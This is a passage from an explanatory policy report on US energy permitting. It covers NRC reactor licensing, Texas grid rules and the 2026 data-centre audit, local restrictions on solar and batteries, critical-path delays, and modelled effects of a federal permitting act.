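The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that the agency's reviews remain rigorous and that the quick decisions show it can keep to a timetable. The staff also published a full safety evaluation for each of the three projects, so outside engineers can look for mistakes. This is a fair answer to the charge that the permits were a formality, but it is less reassuring about future reviews, because the lower-profile rules now being rewritten will determine what the staff have to check. Operating licences will also be a harder test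 than construction permits, which allow the NRC to leave some questions for later.

Staff shortages could slow the NRC's reviews as well as weaken safety. Almost 200 people left the agency in about the first eight months of Trump's second term, according to the Financial Times. It must now review more applications while rewriting most of its rules, often using the same experts for both. Finan thinks higher executive pay could help the NRC keep experienced people without raising everyone's pay. But engineers below executive level do most of the work in a safety review, and Title V's pay section does not cover them.

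### Whether licensing is the main obstacle

Republican leaders of the House energy committee blame "burdensome regulations and a costly licensing process" for the difficulty of expanding nuclear power (E&E News, *House Republicans tee up nuclear licensing reforms*). NuScale's certification is a good example for their case. A slow review costs a company more than the fees, because it must pay its engineers while it waits. Safety rules also affect construction costs. In a 2020 study of US plants, Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed at least 30% of the rise in these costs between 1976 and 1987 to safety requirements.

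The NRC has approved many reactors that nobody built. Since 2012 it has issued combined licences for 14 large reactors, and utilities have finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two cost more than $35 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion, and opened around seven years late. Cheap gas and weak growth in demand led utilities to abandon several of the others.

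Small reactors are supposed to avoid such overruns because factories can make many identical parts. The savings depend on many orders, and the first units are still expensive. Ontario expects to pay C$20.9 billion for four reactors of the Clinch River type, or about C$17,400 per kilowatt. Canada's nuclear regulator licensed construction of the first one in April 2025.

Fuel is another constraint. The Kemmerer and Long Mott reactors need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, which only Russia has sold in commercial quantities. TerraPower announced a delay of at least two years in December 2022 because it had lost that supply, well before it applied for a permit. The Clinch River reactor avoids this problem because it uses ordinary fuel. Section 1502 may help the others eventually, but an enrichment plant takes years to build.

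A developer that applies for a construction permit in January 2027, receives it in 18 months and then builds for four years would open its plant in mid-2032, if the operating licence is ready in time. Halving the permit review would open the plant nine months earlier, while a construction overrun like Vogtle's would delay it by seven years. For the first few plants, cost, fuel and construction therefore look like bigger obstacles than NRC licensing. Licensing will matter more if factories can eventually deliver a reactor in two years, because an 18-month review would then take up much of the schedule.

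### Reactor deals for data centres

Technology companies have signed deals that could help pay for the first plants. The table lists the main new-reactor deals announced between October 2024 and January 2026.

| Buyer | Developer and site | Capacity | Promised date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Kairos Power's Hermes 2 in Tennessee, through TVA | 50 MW | 2030 |
| Google | Kairos Power, several plants | 500 MW in total | By 2035 |
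| Amazon | X-energy and the utility Energy Northwest, Washington state | 320 MW at first, up to 960 MW | Early 2030s |
| Meta | TerraPower, two reactors with options for six more | 690 MW at first | As early as 2032 |
| Meta | Oklo, Pike County, Ohio | Up to 1,200 MW | First phase as early as 2030, all by 2034 |

Some of these agreements are options or early funding rather than firm orders. The list includes none of the three projects the NRC approved in 2026. However, Amazon's plant would use the same design as Long Mott, and Meta's first two reactors would use the same design as Kemmerer, so both projects should benefit from the earlier reviews. Hermes 2 received a construction permit in November 2024, but Kairos later replaced the two planned reactors with a single larger one. The larger reactor would supply 50 MW, about 4% of what Amazon's New Carlisle data centre may draw at peak.

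Restarting a closed reactor is quicker. Microsoft has contracted to buy power from the 835 MW unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner hopes to reopen in 2027, and Google from the 615 MW Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which is due to reopen in early 2029. Both need NRC approval to restart, but they are already built and the agency has decades of records on how they ran. Very few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

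## State and local approval

Most solar farms on private land need approval from a county board, which can refuse a project even if it already has a grid agreement and a buyer. No federal agency can overrule the board, but some states have taken the final decision away from their counties. Texas never gave its counties general zoning powers. Its main grid is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction, so the state writes its own rules for connecting plants and data centres. Texas connects plants faster than most of the country, but in August 2026 it stopped letting new large data centres switch on.

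### What states and counties control

Counties can block a solar farm without banning solar outright. If the zoning rules require panels to be at least 500 feet from every property line, a developer who leases a square 160-acre parcel can put panels on only about 62 acres. Counties can also cap the total area of panels, or declare a moratorium while they write new rules.

State environmental law can require a review where NEPA does not apply. Under the California Environmental Quality Act, a county must study the effects of a large solar farm before approving it, even on private land, and opponents can sue over the study. Texas has no equivalent law. State utility commissions matter most when a utility wants to own the plant or sign a long contract for its output. Batteries must also meet a fire code, which the local fire department usually enforces.

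### How Texas connects power plants

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves about 90% of the state's electricity demand. It adds new plants to the grid using a method called "connect and manage". Engineers study what it takes to connect a plant safely, but the developer doesn't have to wait for upgrades to lines farther away or pay for them. If those lines reach capacity once the plant is running, ERCOT limits the plant's output.

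Suppose three 200 MW solar farms share a line that can carry 500 MW. In most regions, the third farm would probably have to wait for an upgrade. In Texas it can open without the upgrade, but at the sunniest hours the three farms must cut their combined output by 100 MW, or about 33 MW each. If that happens for 600 hours a year, each farm loses 20,000 MWh, about 5% of its annual output, worth $600,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour. Waiting two years for the upgrade would have cost the third developer about $26 million in sales. But the owners of the first two farms also lose $600,000 a year each, without compensation.

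Most estimates of the time from application to operation in Texas are between three and four years, while plants in PJM and California have often taken more than five. The connection method is only part of the reason Texas is faster, because developers there also face little zoning and deal with a single state regulator.

Connecting early leads to lost output. The federal Energy Information Administration reported that ERCOT curtailed 5% of available wind power and 9% of available solar power in 2022, and projected that these shares could reach 13% and 19% by 2035. Congestion on the Texas grid cost about $2.8 billion in 2022. Batteries have since absorbed some of the midday surplus, but a technology company that wants to match a data centre's annual use with Texas solar power still has to contract for somewhat more capacity than it would need without curtailment.

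Other regions can't copy Texas's method just by offering a weaker class of service. They already offer one, called energy service, but it has barely shortened the wait for an agreement. Operators typically study energy service requests in the same clusters as other requests. Texas also has no capacity market like PJM's, so ERCOT does not have to check in advance that a plant's power can reach customers at peak demand.

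Electricity customers in Texas used to pay nearly all the cost of connecting a plant to the transmission system. For plants that connect after 2025, the state limits customers' contribution to $14 million at 138 kilovolts or below and $22.5 million at higher voltages, and the developer pays the rest, according to the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Proposal for Adoption of Amendments to 16 TAC §25.195*. The developer of a 200 MW solar farm with a $20 million connection at 138 kilovolts would pay $6 million, or $30 per kilowatt, which is modest compared with upgrade costs in other regions.

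### Senate Bill 6 and the rules for large loads

Texas has been stricter with data centres. Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, covers customers that request more than 75 MW at one site. It requires the utility commission to set connection standards and addresses how to manage large loads in grid emergencies (Foley & Lardner, *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*).

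The law also covers new data centres beside existing power plants. A rule in the Texas Register (2026) gives ERCOT 120 days to study such an arrangement and the commission another 60 days to decide. In an early case in July 2026, a developer wanted to add a second data centre beside a 265.5 MW wind farm. The two data centres would draw about 525 MW, so even with the wind farm at full output, the site would need the grid for about half its power. The developer argued that this excess should free the second data centre from the curtailment terms that applied to the first. The commission disagreed and ordered that the data centre be able to cut its full load within 30 minutes in an emergency. It also barred the data centre from earning demand-response payments tied to the arrangement, according to Construction Dive.

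Another rule, approved the same month, requires data centres to stay connected through brief voltage disturbances. In E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, an industry representative said the rule would cost her members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. Large power users also dispute ERCOT's authority over retail customers and may sue.

#### What the commission softened

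The commission proposed its main connection standards in March 2026 and adopted a milder version on 18 September. The commission dropped a non-refundable fee and extended the deadlines for switching on, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). The details in the table come from Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026).

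| | March proposal | September rule |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable connection fee | $50,000 per MW | None |
| Initial study fee | Varied with the size of the request | $100,000, the minimum under Senate Bill 6 |
| When the utility must report unused capacity to ERCOT | After the customer misses a milestone by six months | After the customer falls 24 months behind its overall schedule |
| The customer's security deposit after that report | Customer gets 20% back | Customer gets back whatever is left after unpaid bills |

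The dropped fee of $50,000 per megawatt would have come to $25 million for a 500 MW data centre. That is less than two days' revenue, based on Cleanview's estimate of what AI data centres earn. The fee would therefore have been a minor expense for a developer with a customer and a site, but a serious one for a developer holding places for five such sites and planning to build on only one. Under the final rule, the second developer pays $500,000 for its five studies instead of $125 million in fees.

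The longer deadline may do more harm, because a stalled project can now hold grid capacity for two years, about as long as a competitor would need to build a large data centre. Developers can fairly respond that late transformers and turbines also delay serious projects, and that six months left little time for such delays.

#### The pause

By June 2026, customers had asked ERCOT to connect about 474 GW of large loads, roughly 90% of it for data centres (ERCOT, 2026). That is more than five times the grid's record demand of 91.1 GW. That month, regulators approved a new process for studying large loads in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*).

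On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the grid connection process before any more could advance. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, stopped its Batch Zero study and paused approvals to energise data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more (ERCOT, 2026). The audit covers 250 to 300 projects totalling about 200 GW of future demand, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). Developers must explain how they will pay for infrastructure, what public money they expect, and how they will use water. Projects that fail verification or don't answer lose their place in Batch Zero, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

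Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) says that developers can keep building under the order, but at the risk that a finished data centre will have no grid power. Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026) reports BloombergNEF's estimate that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion.

According to Octus, ERCOT plans to publish two reports on 10 December, a week before a public meeting, and every project stays on hold until then. The Batch Zero results, due on 9 April 2027, will be late. An audit makes sense for a queue of this size, much of which is probably speculative, but less so for the 17 large loads, with an eventual demand of 6.6 GW, that had passed every ERCOT check except the final approval to switch on. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center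 audit by December* (2026) reports that they must be audited too.

### How many places restrict renewable energy

Outside Texas, a developer who chooses private land to avoid the federal hold on solar often faces restrictive county ordinances. At the end of 2025, at least 888 state laws and local ordinances in 48 states restricted renewable energy projects, according to *Widespread Local Opposition, Often Driven by Misinformation*, from Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. Of the 888, 865 were local. Across the full total, 416 applied only to wind, 294 only to solar and 123 to both.

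The Sabin Center's *Opposition to Renewable Energy Facilities in the United States* (2025) lists laws that impede large solar, wind and battery projects and the transmission lines that serve them. It separately lists projects that have met organised opposition. The list of local restrictions had 228 entries in May 2023, according to MIT Renewable Energy's *Mapping Resistance* (2023), and 459 at the end of 2024. Not all of the added entries are new restrictions. The center says its search methods improved and turned up ordinances from earlier years, and it sees signs that places are adopting new restrictions more slowly.

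The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Analysis* finds an even higher number, with some form of wind or solar restriction in 975 counties, a little under a third of all US counties. Both it and the Sabin Center want more renewable energy, and the Sabin Center also helps arrange free legal representation for residents who support local projects. The ordinances are real, but these views could affect the counts because someone has to judge when a distance rule becomes a restriction.

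Neither figure shows how much capacity the rules have blocked. The Sabin Center lists 567 contested projects, 322 of them with solar. About 40% have been cancelled, though Campiz-Challe (2026), in *New Sabin Center Reports Find Widespread Restrictions and Misinformation*, cautions that local opposition may not be the only cause. Developers cancelled at least 30% of all large wind and solar projects during siting between 2018 and 2023, according to the Sabin Center (2025), which attributes the cancellations mostly to community opposition and local rules. The center's lists also omit projects that developers never proposed because local ordinances deterred them.

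### Farmland, house prices and views

Objectors often say that solar farms use up good farmland. The Department of Agriculture found that wind and solar plants occupied about 424,000 acres of rural land in 2020, less than 0.05% of the country's farmland. The share can be higher in a county with a large substation, because developers want the same flat, well-drained fields near it that farmers do, and a 1 GW solar farm takes about 6,000 acres. The owner of those fields usually earns more from the lease than from crops, but a tenant farmer loses the use of the land and gets nothing.

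Some evidence supports neighbours' concern that solar farms lower house prices. Elmallah, Hoen and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory studied 1.8 million home sales in six states and found in 2023 that homes within half a mile of a solar farm sold for about 1.5% less than homes two to four miles away. The effect was clear in only three of the states. Researchers at Virginia Tech later estimated that solar farms lowered the value of homes within three miles by 4.8% and raised the value of nearby farmland and vacant land by 19%. For a $300,000 house, the two estimates amount to a loss of $4,500 and $14,400. A developer could afford to compensate the closest neighbours for losses of this size. The rise in land prices helps explain why landowners and homeowners in the same county disagree about solar farms.

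Some people object to solar farms because they dislike the view, and research can't settle a matter of taste. In a national survey by the same Berkeley laboratory, people living near solar farms were about three times as likely to have a positive opinion of them as a negative one. However, neighbours of projects above 100 MW were mostly negative, and plants built for data centres are usually larger than that. Hedges and wider gaps between panels and houses help, but they require more land.

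In *The Pathway to a Just Transition Grows Steeper*, Holm (2026) argues that restrictions keep investment out of the communities that could gain most from it. A large plant can pay for a good part of a rural county's school budget. It may still be reasonable for residents to refuse that money, since the electricity often goes to a data centre in another county.

### Battery fires

Another objection is that the batteries that would let solar power supply a data centre at night can catch fire. On 16 January 2025, a fire broke out in the power company Vistra's 300 MW battery at Moss Landing, California. Officials evacuated more than 1,000 people, and more than half of the batteries in the building burned. Air monitors detected no dangerous levels of hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas that burning lithium batteries can release, but scientists from San José State University found raised levels of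 nickel, cobalt and manganese in nearby marsh soil.

The design made the fire much worse. Vistra had packed the batteries into the turbine hall of an old power station, so the fire could spread through the whole room. Developers now usually put batteries in outdoor containers with gaps between them, and use lithium iron phosphate batteries, which are harder to ignite. If one container burns, firefighters can often let it burn out while they protect the others. EPRI's database of failures shows that incidents per unit of installed capacity fell by 97% between 2018 and 2023.

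The 2026 edition of NFPA 855, the main US fire standard for battery sites, requires manufacturers to set a unit on fire in a large-scale test and show whether the fire spreads to neighbouring units. The standard is binding only where a state or city has adopted it, and many places still use older editions.

Many towns, particularly in New York State, have declared moratoria on large batteries. A six-month pause to adopt the new code and train firefighters is sensible, especially in towns with volunteer fire departments. Some towns have renewed their moratoria repeatedly, which turns a safety measure into a ban. Towns that refuse a project because of the Moss Landing fire also assume that a modern outdoor site is as risky as a hall packed with batteries, which the evidence doesn't support.

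### States that overrule counties

Several states have limited what a county can refuse. Illinois leaves the permit with the county but takes away most of its discretion. Michigan and California let the developer seek approval from a state agency.

| State | How it works | Projects covered | Time limit for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, since 2023 | The county must approve a project that meets state standards and cannot set stricter ones | Commercial wind and solar | None, because the county decides |
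| Michigan, since November 2024 | The developer can apply to the state utility commission if local rules are stricter than the state's or the local government refuses | Solar and batteries of 50 MW or more, wind of 100 MW or more | One year |
| California, since 2022 | The developer can choose the state energy commission instead of the county | Solar and wind of 50 MW or more, batteries of 200 MWh or more | 270 days from a complete application |

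Courts have generally upheld such laws where the legislature clearly meant to override local rules, according to Jenner & Block's *NOT IN MY BACKYARD* (2026). Dozens of Michigan townships and counties still challenged how the state's commission defined acceptable local rules.

Limited evidence suggests that approvals have risen. California gave its first approval under its new route in June 2025, to Darden, a Fresno County project with 1,150 MW of solar and 4,600 MWh of batteries. The state met its 270-day limit, but that period began only when officials accepted the application as complete, and the developer had first applied in late 2023. In Illinois, some county boards have voted against projects that met the state standards, leaving the developers to sue. The Sabin Center singles out Michigan as a state where the adoption of new restrictions may be slowing, but an increase in permits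 would be stronger evidence.

New York's old siting process approved only about five large wind and solar projects between 2011 and 2019. An office that the state created in 2020 approved more than a dozen in its first four years. Developers had also proposed many more projects by then, so the new office does not explain the whole increase. Several of the approved plants later stalled because costs rose.

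A state can also override local bans in exchange for limits on solar development. Maryland's Renewable Energy Certainty Act of 2025 stops counties from banning solar altogether, but the Sabin Center counts it as a restriction because it caps the area of solar farms on certain protected farmland. A developer is probably better off with a cap and a guaranteed route to approval than with no cap and a county board that can reject the project. The cap also gives farmers a limit they can rely on.

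When a state overrides counties, residents who lose their vote on a project can still sue, and they can vote out the legislators who passed the law. Illinois' approach seems the better starting point because the county still holds the hearing and can negotiate over roads and drainage, but it works only if courts enforce the standards quickly. Michigan's approach lets the developer bypass a board that won't agree, and that possibility may be enough to persuade it to.

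### Limits on data centres

Local governments are now using similar powers against data centres. Neighbours object to noise, water use, the loss of farmland and higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks the opposition, counted $98 billion of projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, more than the $64 billion it had found over roughly the previous year. Most of the $98 billion was for projects that were delayed rather than cancelled, and the totals depend heavily on a few very large projects.

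Restrictions have since reached Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Its board voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The Texas pause stops only sites of 75 MW or more from switching on, but ERCOT is also reviewing how data centres as small as 25 MW affect local communities. In April it had 157 medium-sized data centres and cryptocurrency mines on its list, with a combined demand of almost 8.8 GW. Large-load tariffs can address complaints about bills, but not those about noise or water.

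If a data centre is refused approval, the effect on clean power depends on how the site was to be supplied. A distant solar farm with its own grid connection can sell to another buyer, but one that is still raising money may fail without the data centre's contract, because lenders rely on it. A plant designed to supply a data centre next door is most at risk, since its own grid connection may be too small to carry its full output.

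Moratoria also affect which power plants developers choose. A county pause on new applications covers all data centres, whatever powers them. The Texas pause applies to grid connections, so developers can avoid it by staying off the grid, which for now usually means burning gas.

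## How much of the delay comes from regulation

A developer can pursue several approvals at once, so a law that speeds up one may not get the plant open sooner. Federal environmental law causes little of the delay for most solar farms, but more for geothermal plants. The grid connection is often the slowest step for solar. Whether that delay counts as regulatory is partly a matter of definition, because engineers do the connection studies under rules that FERC approves.

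### The critical path

The critical path is the sequence of steps that determines when a project can finish. If a plant needs a permit that takes 24 months and a grid connection that takes 48, and the developer applies for both on the same day, the plant can open after 48 months. Cutting the permit time to 12 months would not let the plant open any sooner, because the developer would still have to wait for the grid connection. If the permit still took 24 months, cutting the grid connection time to 18 months would save 24 months rather than 30, because the permit would then be the slower step.

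When one step can't start until another ends, saving a month on either lets the plant open a month sooner. The table applies this to three kinds of plant, using durations from earlier sections. It assumes that the solar developer needs both federal approval and a grid agreement before building, that the geothermal developer goes through four ten-month assessments in a row, and that the reactor's grid study overlaps with licensing and construction.

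| Months | Solar and batteries on federal land | Geothermal on federal land | Small modular reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review or construction permit | 24 | 40 | 18 |
| Grid study, at the same time | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Drilling before the final approval | None | 16 | None |
| Construction | 35 | 23 | 48 |
| **Total time to opening** | 71 | 79 | 66 |
| Saved by halving the federal review | 0 | 20 | 9 |
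| Saved by halving the grid study | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are rough, because the durations come from different sets of projects. The solar figure also assumes that the agency meets its two-year limit. McKinsey's *Unlocking US federal permitting* found that 61% of full environmental impact statements still took longer than two years in 2023 and 2024, down from 71% before Congress set the limit. A 40-month review would outlast the grid study and determine the opening date.

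Geothermal benefits most from faster reviews because its reviews happen one after another. A developer that waits for its test wells before applying for a grid connection would save only 15 of the 20 months, because the grid study would then finish after the final assessment. The reactor benefits less because construction takes up nearly three-quarters of its schedule.

Reforms can also save more time together than separately. Halving both the review and the grid study would save the solar developer 18 months, although halving the review alone would save nothing. If grid operators shorten their queues, federal reviews will matter more than they do now.

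### What developers say delays them

A permit that isn't on the critical path can still end a project if it is denied. For *Survey of Utility-Scale Wind and Solar Developers Report* (2024), Nilson, Hoen and Rand surveyed 123 people at 62 companies about delays and cancellations. They ran the survey for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory between April and June 2023. The companies accounted for about half of recent US wind capacity and 45% of solar.

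Just over half of the solar respondents said a typical project took four to six years from first local contact to operation, and another 21% said it took longer. Developers cancelled about a third of their wind and solar projects over five years, and half were delayed by six months or more, according to Energize Weekly's *Renewable energy projects are facing increased delays, cancellations, and big losses* (2024).

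Respondents could choose up to three main causes. For cancellations, they most often chose local ordinances or zoning, followed by grid connection and community opposition. The same three causes were the most common for delays, with grid connection first, and supply chains also held up many solar projects. Respondents chose environmental restrictions less often for both. Community opposition delayed the solar projects it affected by an average of about 11 months. Three-quarters of solar respondents thought a state authority would be more likely than a local one to approve a large project, which supports the case for the state siting laws in Michigan and California.

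Fewer than one in five of those invited to take the survey did so, and it focused on staff who handle permits and community relations. They may notice a hostile county board more readily than financing problems. But other evidence also suggests that federal permits are a small part of the problem for most projects. The Hamilton Project's *Eight facts about permitting and the clean energy transition* finds that nearly all wind and solar projects avoid the main triggers for federal permitting, and that federal permitting times have fallen over the past 15 years.

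In *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, Liscow (2025) argues that NEPA contributes significantly to the high cost and slow pace of big American infrastructure projects. Its effect can differ by project, because a long transmission line is far more likely to need a full federal review than a solar farm on private farmland.

The Berkeley survey also predates the Trump administration's hold on solar and wind. The ten largest owners of planned solar and wind projects intended to add 104.8 GW by the end of 2029 (S&P Global, 2025), and the hold puts those plans at risk. PV Tech's *Federal permitting uncertainty threatens US solar deployment* describes a later industry survey that found 11 GW of delayed projects, with some developers entering the permitting process without knowing when it would end. Federal permits would probably rank higher if the Berkeley researchers repeated their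 survey today.

### Planned and actual openings

Most solar projects that get close to construction are eventually built, though often late. Developers expected to add 36 GW in 2024 and finished 31 GW, or 86%, according to Utility Dive. They reported delays to an average of 23% of planned solar capacity in 2022 and 19% in 2023, according to *U.S. electric power sector reported fewer delays for new solar capacity projects* (2024) by the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. In the third quarter of 2025, the share was about 20%, down from 25% a year earlier. The EIA says that delays tend to be short and that developers cancel less than 1% of planned solar capacity in a typical month.

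The Berkeley survey's cancellation rate is much higher because the survey counts projects from the site application onward, while the EIA tracks projects that already have a planned opening date. Grid queues include even earlier proposals, so their dates are less reliable. Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* found nearly 600 GW of projects listed with a first power date in 2026, 11 times the 53 GW of plants of all kinds that opened in 2025.

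Developers planned 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas for 2026, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *U.S. Electric Generating Capacity Expected to Reach Record High in 2026* (2026). If they finish the same share of planned solar as in 2024, about 37 GW will open, which would still be a record. By the start of October 2025, developers had already postponed about 5 GW of the 32 GW of solar due over the next 12 months, according to pv magazine.

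The Washington Examiner's *Hundreds of power projects scrapped this year* reports that wind, solar and batteries made up 93% of the cancelled power projects that Cleanview counted in one year, including more than 86 GW of solar. They also make up about 85% of the capacity in the queues, so they would account for most cancellations whether or not policy singled them out.

### Equipment, taxes and labour

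A project with every permit may still have to wait for equipment. In August 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of large transformers would fall 30% short of US demand that year. Buyers were waiting an average of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. A developer can order a transformer before getting permits, but may lose money if an agency then refuses the project. Uncertainty about permits can therefore delay orders and lengthen the wait for equipment.

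Gas plants are also delayed by a backlog of turbine orders. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 GW. It planned to produce about 20 GW a year from mid-2026, so the backlog would take about four years to clear. Texas took five months to issue the air permit for Amazon's Pecos County plant. A faster permit would therefore save little time for a new buyer of large turbines.

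Tariffs raise the cost of both clean and gas plants. In June 2025, the United States doubled its tariff on most imported steel and aluminium to 50%. Solar frames, transmission towers and transformers contain these metals.

The end of the tax credits is a bigger loss for solar and wind. A developer that did not start construction by 4 July 2026 must open its plant by the end of 2027 to claim a credit. At $1.69 per watt, a 200 MW solar farm costs about $338 million, so a 30% credit is worth about $101 million. A developer that started in time can still lose that money if a permit or grid connection comes too late. Batteries, geothermal plants and reactors can earn the full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033, subject to limits on parts from China and some other countries.

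Many developers hurried to start projects before the July deadline, according to *US clean energy is booming and unraveling at the same time*, which describes a report by the clean-energy business group E2. Companies also cancelled 38 large solar, wind and battery projects in the first quarter of 2026. The rush should keep the number of projects opening high for a few years, so the effect of losing the credit may not fully show until near the end of the decade.

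Power plants and data centres also compete for the same electricians and construction crews. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 45% of construction firms said that labour shortages had delayed their projects.

### Whether electricity limits American AI

Anthropic's *Build AI in America*, published in July 2025, estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. It asked the government to speed up permits for data centres, power plants and transmission lines. In October 2025, OpenAI urged the White House to aim for 100 GW of new generating capacity a year. It said that China added 429 GW in 2024 while the United States added 51 GW, and called the difference an "electron gap". Both companies need large amounts of computing power, so they would benefit directly from faster approvals and public spending on the grid.

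Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was unlikely to hold back AI data centres. Electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of running one, so companies can afford to pay much more for it. The United States built little new capacity for two decades because demand was flat, so China's faster growth does not show that the United States can't build. Epoch expected gas, solar with batteries and flexible demand to cover most of AI companies' power needs.

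The disagreement is mainly about how much a company can shorten delays by spending more. It can outbid others for turbines or use generators that cost more to run, but spending more won't make a county board vote sooner, and the company can't easily buy transformers that haven't been built yet.

Events since then support parts of both arguments. When President Trump announced his AI plan in July 2025, he promised that the country would build as much new electricity capacity as China that year, according to E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. The United States added 53 GW in 2025, its most since 2002, but only about an eighth of what OpenAI said China had added in 2024. The largest AI data centres kept growing anyway, and one now exceeds 1 GW. Developers got around slow grid connections partly by running 4.9 GW of on-site gas plants.

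Problems getting power have still delayed individual sites. In Texas, for example, 6.6 GW of large loads are waiting for final approval to switch on. So far, power seems to have affected where data centres open and what fuel they use more than how fast the industry grows. That could change, because meeting the Berkeley forecast would mean connecting data centres more than twice as fast as the country ever has.

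### What models predict for BAAJA

Several groups modelled BAAJA before it passed. Rhodium Group's *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole economy, including gas pipelines and exports. Three other studies cover only the power sector: Resources for the Future's *Projected Effects of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, *New Nationwide Analysis* by C2ES and Greenline Insights, and the Natural Resources Defense Council's *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026).

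| Model | Capacity | Cost | Emissions, in metric tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | 17–249 GW more clean capacity through 2040 | Household bills $50–78 a year lower in 2040 | 5–148 million lower in 2040 |
| Resources for the Future | 30% more transmission by 2041 | Average system costs 3.5–7% lower | About 1.8 billion lower in total through 2041 |
| C2ES | 170 GW more wind, solar and batteries by 2035 | System costs $11.7 billion lower in 2035 | 173 million lower in 2035 |
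| NRDC | Similar transmission reforms, plus tariffs until 2040 | Focuses on emissions | From 54 million lower to 30 million higher in 2038 |

King and colleagues' range is wide because they varied gas prices, the cost of renewables and economic growth. A second Rhodium study, *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills*, supported by the think tank Third Way, estimated that household electricity prices would be 3–4% lower in 2035. It did not include the November amendment. Senator Whitehouse claims in *On the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act* (Whitehouse, 2026) that the act will cut electricity costs by more than $10 billion a year. That is close to C2ES's estimate for 2035, but the savings will take years to reach that level.

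Most of the benefits in these models come from building more transmission, and the models include little of BAAJA's changes to environmental reviews. They are therefore weak evidence that shorter reviews alone would lower prices or emissions. The benefits also depend on FERC writing its rules quickly. C2ES estimates that if the reforms were delayed until 2030, they would deliver only about 40% of the modelled benefits by 2035. Such a delay is realistic, given how slowly grid operators applied Order 2023.

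NRDC objects that other modellers credit BAAJA with regional planning that FERC had already required in Order 1920. In NRDC's low-emissions case, BAAJA cuts power-sector emissions by 54 million tons in 2038, and Order 1920 cuts another 39 million. The objection is fair, although putting the requirement into law makes it harder for a later commission or a court to undo.

NRDC's high-emissions case is less useful for judging BAAJA because it also assumes cheaper gas, more data centres and a continued block on wind and solar permits through 2028. NRDC ran no matching case without BAAJA, so the emissions increase of 30 million tons could come entirely from these other assumptions. NRDC itself says BAAJA may not account for all of the increase.

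Kircher (2026), in *Potential impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, reaches a more negative conclusion. He compared the actual 2025 with a hypothetical 2025 in which the act was already in full effect. He found at least a 75% probability that the act would raise clean-energy and fossil-fuel revenues, with larger gains for fossil fuels, and increase domestic emissions and deaths from air pollution. He estimated that each extra kilowatt-hour of clean electricity would come with 1.7 kg of added greenhouse gases, more than a coal plant emits to generate the same amount.

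Kircher's analysis includes effects outside the power sector that C2ES and Resources for the Future leave out. But King and colleagues also included many of these effects and still found lower emissions in every case, even with 8–15% more exports of liquefied natural gas. Their study is stronger evidence about the long run because it models how new lines change which plants companies build and operate, which takes years. However, they assumed that clean developers could use the reforms, and a hostile Interior Department could prevent that.

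### The $1.5 trillion figure

Trump administration officials say BAAJA could unlock $1.5 trillion in new energy investment, according to ABC News' *Trump will sign a bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026). The number probably comes from McKinsey, which estimated that $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion of infrastructure spending was going through federal permitting. Business Roundtable's *Bipartisan Permitting Reform Would Help America Build Faster* also uses $1.5 trillion, along with other figures that match McKinsey's. The America First Policy Institute cites McKinsey's range and dates it to 2025.

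McKinsey estimated that projects worth $240 billion to $280 billion enter federal permitting each year and spend an average of four to five years there, weighted by project value. Multiplying the annual value by the average time gives roughly the total value of projects now in the process. That total covers eight sectors, including energy, transport and manufacturing, and counts projects that companies have already proposed, many of which would go ahead without BAAJA.

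If $260 billion of projects enter permitting each year and take 4.5 years to finish, about $1.17 trillion of projects are in permitting at any time. Shortening the process by a year would bring $260 billion of projects forward once. After that, developers would finish permitting for $260 billion a year, as before, unless the shorter wait led them to propose more. McKinsey estimates that a one-year cut would yield at least $22 billion in returns on investment. This is a better measure of the gain from faster permitting, and it is less than 2% of $1.5 trillion.

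### Whether faster permits mainly help gas

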